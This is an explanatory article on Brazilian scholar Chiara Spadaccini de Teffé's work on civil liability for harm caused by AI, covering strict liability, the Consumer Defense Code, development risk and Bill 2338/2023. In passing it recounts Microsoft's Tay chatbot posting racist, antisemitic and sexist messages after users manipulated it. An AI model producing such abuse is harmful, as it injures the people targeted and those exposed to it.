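# Chiara Spadaccini de Teffé on civil liability for harm caused by artificial intelligence in Brazil

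## Teffé's writings and the Brazilian rules on compensation

Chiara Spadaccini de Teffé is a Brazilian scholar of civil law and digital law. Since 2017 she has written about who must compensate people harmed by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, first alone and then with the lawyer Filipe Medon. This is a question of civil liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, which is distinct from criminal punishment and administrative fines. Most of the Brazilian rules come from two statutes, the Civil Code of 2002 and the Consumer Defense Code (CDC), Law 8.078 of 1990. Congress passed both long before there were lawsuits over machine learning systems, and Teffé's work on AI is largely about how far they apply to harm caused by these systems.

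### From internet platforms to AI

Teffé earned her master's degree and doctorate in civil law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ). Her *Currículo Lattes*, the standard public CV of Brazilian academics, lists a 2016 master's dissertation on people's images on the internet, from identifying harm to compensating it. Her 2022 doctoral thesis was on sensitive personal data, a legal category that includes data about health and religion. Gustavo Tepedino, who has written on AI and civil liability, supervised the thesis. In June 2023, the date of the CV, she was teaching civil and digital law at IBMEC, a private institution. She also coordinated research and publications for a postgraduate course in digital law at the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio), which runs the course with UERJ.

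Teffé wrote about internet law before she turned to AI. From 2015 on, she published articles about the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 statute on rights and duties online, and in particular about when a platform is liable for what its users post. AI raises a similar problem, because a system that a company runs can produce something harmful that nobody at the company wrote. Her work on consumer law goes back further, to a 2013 undergraduate thesis on collective non-material harm to consumers.

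Teffé's work on AI and compensation appears in three texts. She wrote the earliest, "Quem responde pelos danos causados pela IA?" ("Who answers for the damage caused by AI?"), alone, and it was published on 24 October 2017 in JOTA, a Brazilian legal news outlet. In it she discusses who is liable for damage caused by AI, compulsory insurance, and development risk, which is a danger that the most advanced science could not detect when the product went on the market.

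Teffé wrote the next work with Medon, a chapter in Frazão and Mulholland's 2019 collection *Inteligência Artificial e Direito*. It addresses the narrower question of whether company directors are personally liable when a decision they make with the help of AI harms someone. The part on possible approaches under civil liability grew from about five pages in the first edition to about twelve in the second.

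The third text is Teffé and Medon's 2020 article *Responsabilidade civil e regulação de novas tecnologias*, published in the *Revista Estudos Institucionais*. They keep the business setting and three of the chapter's subheadings, but first ask a wider question about which liability regime should apply when people act on an AI system's decision or recommendation. Much of the article is a survey in which they quote other scholars at length, often without endorsing them, so a view that appears there is not necessarily Teffé and Medon's.

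Her other publications on AI up to mid-2023 mostly concern data and surveillance. For example, in *O Direito Civil na Era da Inteligência Artificial* (2020), a collection edited by Tepedino and Silva, she and E. R. Fernandes wrote about the handling of sensitive data in facial recognition.

### Harm, causal link and fault

A claim for compensation in Brazil starts from articles 186 and 927 of the Civil Code. Under article 186, a person commits an unlawful act by violating a right and causing harm to someone else through a voluntary act or omission, negligence or recklessness. Under article 927, anyone who causes harm by an unlawful act must repair it.

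Harm includes financial loss, such as medical bills and missed wages, and what Brazilian lawyers call moral damage, which covers pain, humiliation and injury to a person's dignity. Article 186 expressly covers moral damage without financial loss. The amount of compensation depends on the extent of the harm, because the aim is to repair and not to punish, but a judge may reduce it if a slight fault caused a grossly disproportionate loss.

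The causal link connects that harm to the defendant's conduct or activity. A defendant can break it by showing that the victim alone, a third party alone, or an unavoidable external event caused the accident.

Fault is the element that varies. It covers intent, negligence, recklessness and lack of skill, and in practice a judge compares what the defendant did with what a careful person in the same position would have done. Brazilian lawyers call liability that requires proof of fault, as well as harm and causation, *responsabilidade subjetiva*, or fault-based liability. Under the ordinary rule of civil procedure, the claimant must prove fault. This is often manageable after a car crash, where witnesses and traffic rules help, but it is much harder when the claimant has to find the careless step in the design, training or supervision of someone else's software.

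### Liability without fault in the Civil Code

Strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*) drops that element. The victim proves harm and a causal link, and the defendant's care is beside the point.

Under the sole paragraph of article 927 of the Civil Code, a person must repair harm regardless of fault in the cases a statute specifies, and also where the activity that person normally carries on creates, by its nature, risk for the rights of others. The second ground, the risky-activity clause, applies only to activities the defendant does regularly, so a one-off act does not count. The risk must also come from the nature of the activity and not merely from doing it badly. Congress did not list the activities that qualify, so judges decide, and whether the use of AI is among them is disputed.

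Article 931 is more specific, making businesses and individual entrepreneurs liable, regardless of fault, for harm caused by products they put into circulation, subject to special statutes. It does not require the victim to be a consumer, as confirmed by a statement that jurists adopted at the Civil Law Conferences of Brazil's Federal Justice Council, which is influential with judges but not binding on them. The article does not mention a defect either, but commentators commonly read some such condition into it, since otherwise the maker of a kitchen knife with no defect would be liable whenever someone was cut by it.

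### The Consumer Defense Code

The CDC has the more developed rules for most everyday accidents with products and services, and its central idea is the defect. Under article 12, a product is defective when it lacks the safety that may legitimately be expected of it. The judge considers how the supplier presented the product, its reasonably expected uses and risks, and when it went into circulation. A product is not defective just because a better one later reaches the market.

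A product may be defective because of its design, its manufacture or assembly, or poor information about its use and risks. A well-built machine can therefore be defective if it lacks warnings. The manufacturer, producer, builder and importer are liable. A shop that only sold the product is liable in fewer cases, mainly when nobody can identify the maker.

Under Article 14, the parallel rule for services, suppliers are liable without fault for harm caused by defects in providing a service or by inadequate information about its risks. The test is again the safety that the consumer can expect. The one exception is that independent professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, are personally liable only for fault.

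Suppliers have few defenses and must prove them. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it did not put the product on the market, that the product had no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was exclusively to blame. A service supplier can do so by proving that the service had no defect or that the consumer or a third party was exclusively to blame. This burden of proof matters a great deal for AI because the victim does not have to examine the system to find what went wrong.

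Article 17 extends these rules to people who bought nothing by treating every victim of the accident as a consumer. If a bottle explodes in a supermarket, a customer in the next aisle has the same claim as the person holding it.

Brazilian law distinguishes a dangerous defect from a *vício*, a flaw that makes a product unfit for its purpose or lowers its value without injuring anyone. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops after five minutes has a flaw, while one whose battery catches fire and burns the owner has a defect. The buyer of a flawed product can demand repair and, if the supplier does not fix it within thirty days, choose a replacement, a refund or a lower price. Buyers have thirty days to complain of a flaw in a non-durable product and ninety days for a durable one, whereas someone injured by a defect has five years to sue.

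Teffé and Medon are more definite about the CDC than about the Civil Code. They write that one can consider ("pode-se cogitar") a regime based on the Civil Code's risky-activity clause. Where there is a consumer relationship, they write that the CDC and its strict liability should apply, provided the harm from AI fits the category of a flaw or a defect.

### A delivery robot on the pavement

Suppose a company delivers restaurant meals with small wheeled robots, and one of them swerves on the pavement and knocks over a passing woman, breaking her wrist. She has no contract with anyone involved. A different firm built the robot and its software. In discussions of AI liability, that firm is called the developer, and the delivery company, which uses the system in its business, is called the deployer.

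The woman has to prove that she was harmed and that the robot caused the harm, whatever rule she relies on. Medical records, payslips and street camera footage would probably be enough.

To win a fault-based claim under articles 186 and 927, she also has to show that somebody was careless. For example, the delivery company may have kept the fleet on the street after reports of earlier swerves, or the remote supervisor may have been watching something else. If she can't show carelessness, because the company followed the maintenance schedule and the developer tested the software as any competent firm would, she loses the claim, even though she broke her wrist through no fault of her own.

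Under the risky-activity clause, the company's good maintenance record no longer helps it, because the dispute is over whether the activity itself creates risk. The woman's lawyer would say that regularly sending driverless vehicles through crowds of pedestrians for profit is risky by nature. The company would answer that such a slow vehicle is no more dangerous than a bicycle. Both positions are reasonable, and the text of article 927 does not settle the question.

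Under the CDC, she does not need that argument. The delivery company was supplying a service to consumers when the accident happened, so article 17 lets her claim as if she were a consumer, against the developer under article 12 and the delivery company under article 14. If both are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so she may claim the whole sum from either, and whichever pays may seek contribution from the other. To avoid liability, they must prove that there was no defect, or that she or a third party was exclusively to blame. A pedestrian may legitimately expect a delivery robot not to run into her, which makes the absence of a defect hard to prove, though not impossible. The developer might show that the robot was avoiding a child who had run into its path, and that no design could have avoided hitting one of them.

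Her CDC claim would be much harder to sustain if the robot had been carrying spare parts between two warehouses of the same manufacturer, because no consumer would have been receiving the delivery. She could still rely on article 931 against the business that put the robot into circulation, and on the risky-activity clause against the business that was operating it.

### Whether the existing rules are flexible enough

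Every route in the example depends on a phrase that a judge must interpret, whether it is negligence, risk "by its nature" or the safety that may legitimately be expected. Some Brazilian civil lawyers see this openness as a strength. Teffé and Medon quote Tepedino, who argues that detailed regulation cannot keep up with rapid innovation. He argues that general clauses and principles, read in light of the Constitution, let judges set standards of conduct for cases the legislator did not foresee.

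Teffé and Medon do not assume that this will be enough. They point out that reliable data on the long-term effects of AI are scarce and that the harm a particular robot or system will do is hard to foresee, which makes the work of judges and legislators more difficult. The prospect of paying compensation may push firms to make safer and clearer products, but it may also slow innovation and discourage businesses from adopting new technology. Teffé and Medon want the law to prevent harm as well as compensate for it, and they warn against legal pessimism about technology.

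They see no general solution for now to the question of who should pay and under which liability regime. The answer depends on the people involved, their duties, the type of AI and its degree of autonomy, meaning its capacity to reach results that its makers did not specify and may be unable to foresee. So when they turn to the individual rules, they have not yet settled the question they raise at the start of the article, which is whether the existing liability regimes are flexible enough to handle conflicts between people and AI or Brazil needs new ones.

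## Strict liability and who should pay

Teffé and Medon consider several ways to hold someone liable for harm from AI without proof of fault, to see how far the existing rules can apply. They propose most of these tentatively, and much of the detail and many of the objections come from other scholars they cite. The approaches differ in what the victim has to prove and whom she would sue.

### The owner of an animal

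Under article 936 of the Civil Code, the owner or keeper of an animal must pay for the harm it causes unless they prove that the victim was at fault or that the harm was due to force majeure. Showing that a dog had always been gentle is not a defense. Teffé and Medon suggest that a similar rule could apply to AI, so that whoever is responsible for a system bears the risk of its unpredictability.

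A dog and a learning system can both do things nobody told them to do, and both have a keeper who benefits from them. Tepedino and Silva (2019), in *Desafios da inteligência artificial em matéria de responsabilidade civil*, find the same idea among Italian and Portuguese writers. Some of those writers instead compare AI to an inanimate object in someone's custody. On that view, a business that uses a robot pays as its guardian because it gets the use of the robot.

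The Lithuanian scholars Paulius Čerka, Jurgita Grigienė and Gintarė Sirbikytė reject the comparison between AI and animals in a 2015 article that Teffé and Medon cite. They argue that an algorithmic process is closer to rational human thought than to an animal's instincts, and they presume that an AI system can understand the consequences of its actions. They conclude that strict liability for animals cannot be extended to AI.

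This reply is not very strong, because article 936 does not depend on how animals think. Teffé and Medon quote Tepedino and two co-authors, who explain that the modern basis of the rule is risk, so whoever has the use of the animal bears the risk of the harm it does. That reason would still hold if the animal were much cleverer.

Custody is a bigger problem for the analogy. A dog usually has one keeper, who can control it. The delivery company in the earlier example keeps its robots in a depot, but the developer may be able to change how they all behave with a software update. The animal rule would make the deployer liable, even though the developer may have the most control.

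### How much risk is enough

The risky-activity clause avoids the comparison with animals, but a judge has to decide how risky an activity must be. Anderson Schreiber, a civil law professor at UERJ, would confine the clause to activities with a high degree of risk, in a 2015 text that Teffé and Medon quote. These activities either involve inherently harmful goods, such as explosives, firearms or radioactive material, or use methods that can do great harm, as in handling nuclear energy. On his reading, it doesn't matter whether the defendant is a business or made a profit.

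A delivery robot moving at walking pace would probably not meet that threshold. An AI system that controls the gates of a dam would, but the dam would meet it even without AI. If Schreiber's 2015 reading is right, the use of AI will rarely be the reason the clause applies.

Tepedino and Silva are more open to applying the clause. They think it is, in principle, an adequate solution to treat activities that make widespread use of AI as risky. But they warn against invoking the clause indiscriminately, and want judges to look closely at each activity, the particular system and its context. Teffé and Medon quote this passage in a footnote to their own suggestion that the clause could apply.

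Much of the disagreement is about what a judge should compare the activity with. Many people expect driverless cars to reduce crashes overall, which makes them look less risky than human drivers. The Italian scholar Ugo Ruffolo, whom Tepedino and Silva discuss, replies that these cars will also injure people who would not otherwise have been hurt, for example when a hacker interferes with a vehicle. The cars could therefore create a new danger for some people even if they make driving safer overall.

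By contrast, the American scholar Ryan Abbott would apply fault-based liability when a supplier shows that its automated system is safer than a reasonable person, to encourage firms to build safer systems. Tepedino and Silva describe support for fault-based liability as a minority position in the literature on AI.

Ruffolo's argument fits the wording of article 927 better than Abbott's, because the clause covers any activity that by its nature creates risk for others, with no exception for activities that are safer than what they replaced. But ordinary driving and much of daily life also create risk for others, so without a threshold like Schreiber's, the clause would leave little room for fault-based liability.

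### Doing without the causal link

Teffé and Medon raise the possibility of an aggravated form of strict liability for situations of greater risk. The idea comes from the Brazilian jurist Fernando Noronha, who says the law developed in two stages. Jurists first accepted that some activities should carry liability without fault. They then began to accept special cases in which the victim does not have to prove a causal link either, as long as the harm is a risk characteristic of the defendant's activity.

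An example from Tepedino and Silva shows why Noronha's theory might appeal to a victim. A smart fire detector fails to alert the owner and the fire brigade, and the building burns down. The fault could lie with the shop that sold the detector, the developer of its data-processing software, the developer of its alert software, or the internet provider. Even under ordinary strict liability, the owner has to connect the loss to a particular defendant. Under Noronha's theory, the owner could argue that an undetected fire is exactly the risk that goes with supplying fire detectors.

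Tepedino and Silva still require a causal link. They note that Brazilian scholars and courts have long required the defendant's conduct to be the direct and immediate cause of the harm, which many now understand as its necessary cause. They think the existing doctrine on multiple causes can handle accidents involving several systems, and existing defenses can handle hacking.

The objection to dropping the link is that a firm could have to pay for harm another firm caused. If the internet connection failed and the detector worked perfectly, its supplier might still have to pay for the building. Teffé and Medon mention Noronha's theory only for "specific situations" and do not identify them, so a judge would have very little guidance on when to apply it.

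### Presuming a defect

The CDC gives consumers a firmer basis for a claim, but only if a defect caused the harm. Teffé and Medon use the words of Caitlin Mulholland, a Brazilian civil law scholar, to present a solution from the American law professor David Vladeck's 2014 work on driverless cars. Under this solution, the harm itself proves the defect, and the supplier pays because it is best placed to bear the loss.

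Some scholars go further and would presume that any harm caused by AI results from a human failure in design, manufacture, assembly or information. They borrow the American doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court presume negligence if such an accident would not ordinarily happen without it, the defendant controlled the object, and no other explanation is plausible. The defendant may rebut the presumption.

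Vladeck's presumption would change less in Brazil than in the United States, because the CDC already puts the burden of proof on the supplier. It would add a lot only if suppliers could not rebut it, in which case they would pay even for accidents that no design could have prevented. Some authors also dispute that an unexpected decision by a self-learning system is a defect.

Tepedino and Silva think that all suppliers in the consumer chain can be liable, including the developers of software and algorithms, subject to the lighter rules for shops. They point out that articles 12 and 14 of the CDC already cover a range of suppliers, so developers' liability isn't new in Brazil, although writers abroad have presented it as a novelty.

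### Eight possible defendants

Where the CDC does not apply, the choice of defendant is much more open. Teffé and Medon list eight possible defendants that other authors have proposed, without ranking them. Most are developers, deployers or users, though these roles can overlap.

| Candidate | Usual role | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the intellectual property rights | Developer | A university may only license the code |
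| Producer of the device or designer of the AI | Developer | Two separate firms may do these jobs |
| Supplier, seller or intermediary | Between developer and deployer | A shop may know nothing about the system |
| Business that exploits the AI | Deployer | It may depend on the developer for every update |
| Owner of the device | Deployer or user | A leasing company may own robots that it never operates |
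| User | User | The user may also be the victim |
| Trainer of the machine | Developer | A deployer may train the system on its own data |
| The robot itself | None of them | It has no legal personality in Brazil and no money |

Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal scholar whom Teffé and Medon quote, argues that third parties are sometimes better placed than the people responsible for a robot to prevent harm. He calls such a third party the "least-cost avoider" of the risk. For example, if a warehouse keeps leaving pallets across a marked robot lane, moving the pallets may be cheaper than redesigning the robots.

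### Deep pockets, insurance and robots as persons

Another approach considers who can afford to pay. Under the "deep pocket" theory, which Teffé and Medon take from Čerka and his co-authors, those who engage in dangerous activities should compensate society from their profits. Whoever can best manage the risk acts as a kind of guarantor, preferably through compulsory liability insurance.

The theory does not distinguish between having money and being able to manage a risk, though a party can have one without the other. Suppose a start-up with four employees writes the software for a national supermarket chain's cleaning robots. The chain can pay a large judgment, but only the start-up can correct the software. Making the chain pay would protect victims, and it would improve safety if the chain used its contract to press the start-up for better software.

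Teffé had already discussed insurance in her 2017 JOTA article, and she and Medon reproduce the passage. It describes a European Parliament resolution from that year that proposed compulsory insurance for robots, modelled on car insurance. Car insurance covers human acts and failures, but the new insurance would have to take account of everyone potentially responsible along the chain. A guarantee fund would compensate victims where no policy applied. Teffé presents insurance as an important proposal but does not set out a scheme for Brazil in this passage.

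Insurance would let victims collect compensation without waiting for a court to decide who in the supply chain is liable. But it would be hard to price, because insurers set premiums from past claims and, as Teffé and Medon point out, long-term data is scarce.

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution also asked the European Commission to consider creating an "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Neither idea became EU law. In a 2020 resolution, the Parliament said AI systems did not need legal personality and asked for compulsory insurance only for operators of high-risk systems. The Commission's 2022 draft directive on AI liability included neither proposal and was withdrawn in 2025.

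Vladeck also considers making the vehicle itself liable, provided the law makes it a legal person and requires it to have adequate insurance. The vehicle would have no money of its own, so the victim would depend on the insurance for compensation, and the people who built the vehicle might escape a claim altogether. Teffé and Medon note only that scholars debate legal personhood. Tepedino and Silva insist that the duty to compensate falls on people, and that a court should examine the conduct of the person responsible for the system.

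### Splitting a R$100,000 loss

Suppose the woman knocked over by the delivery robot needs surgery and loses R$100,000 in all. A court could hold three firms jointly and severally liable under the CDC: the developer, the delivery company and a contractor that supervised the robots remotely. She could then claim the full amount from the delivery company alone.

The delivery company then seeks contribution from the other two. Under the CDC, the shares depend on how much each firm contributed to the harm. If the court puts 60% on the developer, 30% on the delivery company and 10% on the contractor, the delivery company recovers R$60,000 from the developer and R$10,000 from the contractor, and bears the remaining R$30,000.

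If the contractor is insolvent, the other two divide its share equally under article 283 of the Civil Code. The developer's share rises to R$65,000 and the delivery company's to R$35,000, but the woman still has her R$100,000.

Vladeck warns that contribution can be an "empty gesture", because if nobody can identify the cause of an accident, the manufacturer that paid will probably have no grounds for recovering anything from the others. He suggests it might be fairer to divide the loss among all those who built and maintained the system. Brazilian law partly solves this problem, because article 283 also presumes equal shares. With no evidence of the cause, each firm in the example might bear about R$33,333. But the firm that paid would first have to show that the other two were liable.

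### Whether a case-by-case answer is enough

For Teffé and Medon, which of these routes applies depends on factors such as the parties' duties and the system's autonomy. These are sensible things for a judge to consider, but the article does not explain how much each should count, or even in which direction autonomy should count.

A more autonomous system is harder to predict, which is a reason to make the deployer strictly liable. It also leaves the deployer with less control, which could be a reason to shift some of the burden to the developer. Tepedino and Silva similarly ask whether users with less power to intervene should bear less responsibility, and answer that it depends on how each system works.

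Consumers lose little from this uncertainty, because they can rely on the CDC. Someone rejected for a job by faulty screening software is worse off. She would have trouble presenting herself as a consumer, and sorting résumés is far less dangerous than handling explosives. She probably has to prove fault unless a judge reads the risky-activity clause broadly or she has a claim under data protection law. She would want to know which rule applies before paying for a lawsuit.

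Teffé and Medon call the case-by-case answer a first step and say they wrote the article to stimulate debate. They also call for reassessing the existing liability regimes. Their article doesn't contain a draft rule, and the attempts to write one have come from Congress.

### Bill 2338/2023

The Senate appointed a committee of jurists to prepare an AI bill, and Medon co-moderated its hearing on civil liability on 13 May 2022. In the transcript, included in Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he says that full compensation for victims should be the guiding aim. He also asks whether Brazil needs new legislation on liability, since different AI systems carry different risks and call for different legal solutions. This is close to the position he had taken with Teffé.

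Schreiber argued at the hearing that a single regime for all uses of AI would be a mistake, much like a single regime for every medical technique. He saw no gap in the law, because AI is an instrument and the activities that use it already have rules. He also said that AI would undoubtedly be subject to strict liability in Brazil. This is hard to reconcile with his 2015 reading of the risky-activity clause, unless he had since accepted a lower threshold. Mulholland wanted strict liability as the general rule, and argued that unknown risks should be treated as high or even prohibited risks.

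The next year Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, proposed general rules for developing and using AI in Brazil. Article 27 of the original text requires a supplier or operator whose system causes harm to repair the harm in full, whatever the system's degree of autonomy. Liability is strict for high-risk systems, while for other systems the judge presumes fault and the defendant has to disprove it. The CDC continues to govern consumer claims.

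This would have helped the rejected job applicant, because recruitment software was on the bill's high-risk list. But the bill would have made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable "to the extent of their participation" in the harm. Read literally, this could mean that, outside consumer cases, a victim would have to collect R$60,000, R$30,000 and R$10,000 from three separate firms, and would lose the R$10,000 if the contractor owing it was insolvent.

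The Senate passed a different text on 10 December 2024. It dropped the two-level rule and left consumer claims to the CDC and other claims to the Civil Code and special statutes. When choosing the regime, the judge must consider the system's level of risk, the kind of people or firms involved, whether they already have their own liability regime, and the system's autonomy, which made no difference to the duty to compensate in the original bill. The judge must also reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or if the way the system works makes proof excessively burdensome.

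The Senate's criteria closely resemble the ones Teffé and Medon listed in 2020 and have the same drawback. Under them, the job applicant would no longer know in advance that liability was strict, although the reversed burden of proof could make a fault-based claim much easier to win.

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which could still change the liability chapter. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote pending an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still drafting his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). On 1 October the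 bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*). No news of a vote had appeared by early December.

Mulholland (2026) critically analyses the bill's liability regime in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*. In a study of the Senate's text, the industry federation of Minas Gerais, FIEMG (2025), argues that the lack of a specific legal framework for AI creates legal uncertainty, and asks for clear rules that promote innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights. The Senate's text would only partly clarify companies' liability. A firm that sells to consumers would know that the CDC applies, but a firm that screens job applicants would still have to wait for a judge to choose the regime.

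## Harm from behaviour nobody could foresee

Consumers have the strongest claims under Brazilian law, but a supplier can defeat a claim by proving that its product had no defect. That defence is easier to argue for systems that keep learning after they are sold, because the harmful behaviour may not have existed at the time of sale. Teffé and Medon call the unpredictability of such systems one of the features of AI that most need attention.

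Teffé and Medon's examples include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist, antisemitic and sexist messages within hours of its debut on Twitter in 2016. They repeat the French lawyer Marie Soulez's question of whether the designer, the user, the owner or the chatbot should answer for Tay's error.

### Faulty robots and robots that learn

Some legal writers would separate harm caused by a faulty robot from harm caused by a robot that works as designed but learns an unexpected response. Teffé and Medon take this distinction from Juliana Campos, who wrote in 2019 about producers' liability under Portuguese law. The rules on defective products cover harm caused by a faulty robot, whether it has one of the usual defects or a fault that science could not yet detect.

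Campos argues that a robot with a deep capacity to learn can hurt someone without any failure by the producer. These robots are unpredictable, so an unexpected response may not be the producer's fault. She describes this as "não é defeito, é feitio", roughly "it isn't a flaw, it's just how the robot is".

This argument is weaker in Brazil than it first looks, because even a carefully made product can fail the CDC's test of legitimately expected safety. Suppose a care robot learns to lift patients by one arm and dislocates a man's shoulder. The robot was less safe than he was entitled to expect, no matter how well its learning software worked.

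A design defect is normally a mistake in the plans or a bad choice of materials. In a 2019 chapter that Teffé and Medon quote, Eduardo Magrani, Priscilla Silva and Rafael Viola ask whether a decision that an AI system reached through self-learning can also count as one, or whether it is an independent development that cannot be attributed to the design.

Teffé and Medon don't say how the law should treat harm from behaviour nobody could foresee. One possible answer is to look at the choices the designers did make: whether the product would keep learning after sale, what it would learn from, and which actions would stay off limits whatever it learned. On this view, the design of Microsoft's chatbot Tay was defective because it let strangers on Twitter influence the chatbot without adequate safeguards. To avoid liability by blaming the users who fed Tay abuse, Microsoft would have to show that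 they alone were at fault.

### Development risk as a defence

A supplier might instead admit that the product was dangerous but argue that nobody could have known. This defence is called development risk. The usual example is thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took in the late 1950s and early 1960s and that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies.

Teffé wrote in her 2017 JOTA article that a robot's manufacturer or owner might use the plea to try to avoid liability, and she and Medon reused the relevant passages in their 2020 article. The plea requires that the danger came to light only after the launch, through accidents or through new studies and tests. The standard is the most advanced science of the time, so a firm's own ignorance is not enough if researchers elsewhere had already found the danger.

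The argument for excusing the supplier has four steps:

1. Under the CDC, a supplier pays only if its product lacked the safety that the consumer could legitimately expect.
2. No expectation is legitimate if it goes beyond the most advanced technology of its time.
3. When this product went on sale, nobody could have detected the danger.
4. The product therefore disappointed no legitimate expectation, and the supplier, which had met its duties of care and safety, owes nothing.

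The second step is the doubtful one. A woman who took thalidomide expected a sedative that would not harm her child, and had no view about the limits of pharmacology. The argument replaces her expectation about the product with one about what its maker could know, which brings back something close to the question of fault that strict liability was supposed to remove.

The argument against excusing the supplier starts from the consumer's position. She does not fully know the product's risks or how well science understands them, and it injures her during normal use. If the law excuses the supplier, she alone bears the loss that results from the technology's uncertainty.

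In *Responsabilidade Civil e Inteligência artificial* (2019), Christine Albiani, a lawyer who cites Teffé's article, reports the view that this result would contradict Brazilian law, because Congress imposed no-fault liability on suppliers to protect vulnerable consumers.

The consumer should not bear the loss alone, because she did not know about the danger, but neither did the supplier. A public compensation fund could also protect her. To justify making the supplier pay, one must also argue that it profits from the product, decides when to launch it, and can spread the cost over all its customers through prices or insurance. This argument is persuasive for a large manufacturer, but less so for a start-up with a dozen customers.

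In these passages, Teffé attributes both arguments to others ("há quem entenda", or "there are those who think"), and the 2020 article contains no verdict on them. Albiani comes closer to taking a position. She expects strict liability to fall on the business that makes and profits from the AI until Congress legislates, but warns that taking this to an extreme would discourage investment.

Albiani also raises a problem with article 8 of the CDC, which allows products to carry only risks that are normal and foreseeable given their nature and use. If nobody can predict what a system will learn, perhaps it should not be sold, but many systems need real-world experience to improve.

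### Development risk as a reason to pay

Brazilian writers also use "development risk" in the opposite sense, as a reason to make the supplier pay. When one of them speaks of "adopting" the theory, it is worth checking which sense they mean. Mulholland, whom Teffé and Medon quote alongside the arguments from JOTA, suggests that the theory could justify making the businesses that develop or exploit AI liable. She bases this on social solidarity, a constitutional principle that favours sharing a loss over leaving it with the victim. Her theory has four elements:

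- The harm has a causal link to an AI system.
- At the time of the initial programming, it was virtually impossible to foresee the system's potential for harm.
- The system's autonomous learning, without human interference, caused the harm.
- No human can explain the process that led the system to the harmful decision.

Mulholland adapts the first three from the general theory of development risk, and she changes the third substantially. In the general theory, later scientific progress reveals a defect in the product. Thalidomide was dangerous from the start, and only people's knowledge of it changed. A robot that learns a harmful response may have been safe when sold, so the product changed too. Learned behaviour therefore fits development risk poorly in either sense, unless the original danger was the robot's capacity to learn harmful responses.

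She also raises the possibility that making firms pay on this basis would set technology back, because managing the risks might cost too much to justify investing in fully autonomous systems. But if firms were excused, the injured would bear the cost, and a firm that had to pay might still sell its products but limit what they can learn. By the Senate hearing in 2022, Mulholland seemed more concerned about the danger than about lost investment, and she wanted unknown risks treated as high or even prohibited.

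### A wheelchair that learns to reverse

Suppose a company sells an electric wheelchair that steers itself and keeps learning from its user's surroundings. Over several weeks in a small flat, one chair learns to free a wheel caught on a door frame by reversing sharply. When a wheel later catches in a doorway at a friend's building, the chair reverses hard and tips down the stairs behind it, breaking the user's hip. The company had tested the model for thousands of hours, and no chair had ever learned this manoeuvre.

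The company would plead development risk, since no test available at the time of sale had revealed the manoeuvre. On Mulholland's theory, the same fact helps the user. The chair caused the harm, nobody foresaw the manoeuvre, and the chair learned it unaided. But if engineers can work out from the chair's records why it reversed, the theory's fourth element is missing, and the user can only bring an ordinary claim that the chair was defective. It would be strange if a clear explanation of the accident left the user worse off, so Mulholland's theory makes more sense as an addition to the CDC than as a substitute for it.

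Both uses of development risk also depend on how one describes the danger, since almost any accident involving a learning system is unforeseeable if described narrowly enough and foreseeable if described broadly enough. Nobody could have foreseen that the chair would suddenly reverse in this doorway, but any competent engineer could have foreseen that a chair that keeps learning how to move might one day learn a dangerous movement.

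The broader description is the better one for judging the company's defence, because development risk covers dangers that science could not detect, and the unpredictability of learning systems is well known. The company could have fitted a rear sensor, or a limit on reversing speed that learning could not override. Leaving these out looks like an ordinary design defect. Under the broader description, Mulholland's second element is also missing, but the user no longer needs her theory.

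If no precaution would have worked, the chair would have what some lawyers call a development gap, a danger that people know about but do not yet know how to remove. Alan Araújo de Sousa distinguishes this from development risk in his master's dissertation, *Responsabilidade Civil pelo Fato Imprevisível do Sistema de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). Such a company knows enough to delay the launch or switch off the learning, so it has a weaker excuse than a company that faced an unknown danger.

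AI can also pose real development risks. In 2013, researchers showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a neural network misread it. A company that sold a camera system several years earlier might honestly say that nobody knew of this danger, but a company selling one today could not.

Under article 10 of the CDC, a supplier that discovers a danger in a product after putting it on the market must immediately inform the authorities and consumers. If the wheelchair company stays silent after the first accident and another chair falls, the second victim can base a claim on the missing warning, even if nobody could have known of the danger when the chair was sold.

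### Development risk in the courts

The CDC does not mention development risk. Souza Netto, Guilherme and Garcel (2021), in *A responsabilidade civil pelos riscos do desenvolvimento no ordenamento jurídico brasileiro*, contrast this with European Union law, which generally treats development risk as a defence. Both sides in Brazil can find support in the CDC's text. Article 12 does not list development risk among its defences, but it does list the absence of a defect, and the date the product went into circulation is relevant to whether it was defective.

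Rocha and Freire argue that the CDC supports liability for development risk. They also see such liability as a way to give citizens more security and more political and social power.

In May 2020, the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for interpreting federal statutes, sided with the consumer in the case discussed in *"Caso SIFROL" e riscos do desenvolvimento* (2021). A woman with Parkinson's disease had become a compulsive gambler while taking the drug Sifrol, and the leaflet had not warned of this side effect. The court held that a development risk is a defect that exists from the product's conception, even if nobody can perceive it at first.

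The court also classed development risk as an "internal fortuitous event". As Albiani explains, an unavoidable event does not excuse the defendant when it is connected with the defendant's activity. The ruling came from a single panel, concerned a medicine and does not bind other judges. Still, it makes the defence that Teffé described in 2017 hard to use in consumer cases.

Sousa reaches a similar result for AI. Much like Campos, he distinguishes unforeseeable behaviour caused by a programming failure from unforeseeable behaviour that comes from the nature of AI, but he doesn't excuse the supplier. He concludes that harmful unforeseeable behaviour can count as a defect or as an internal fortuitous event. Where there is no consumer relationship, he relies on the Civil Code's general clauses on strict liability. The jurists at the Civil Law Conferences adopted a statement that one of these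 clauses, article 931, covers development risks.

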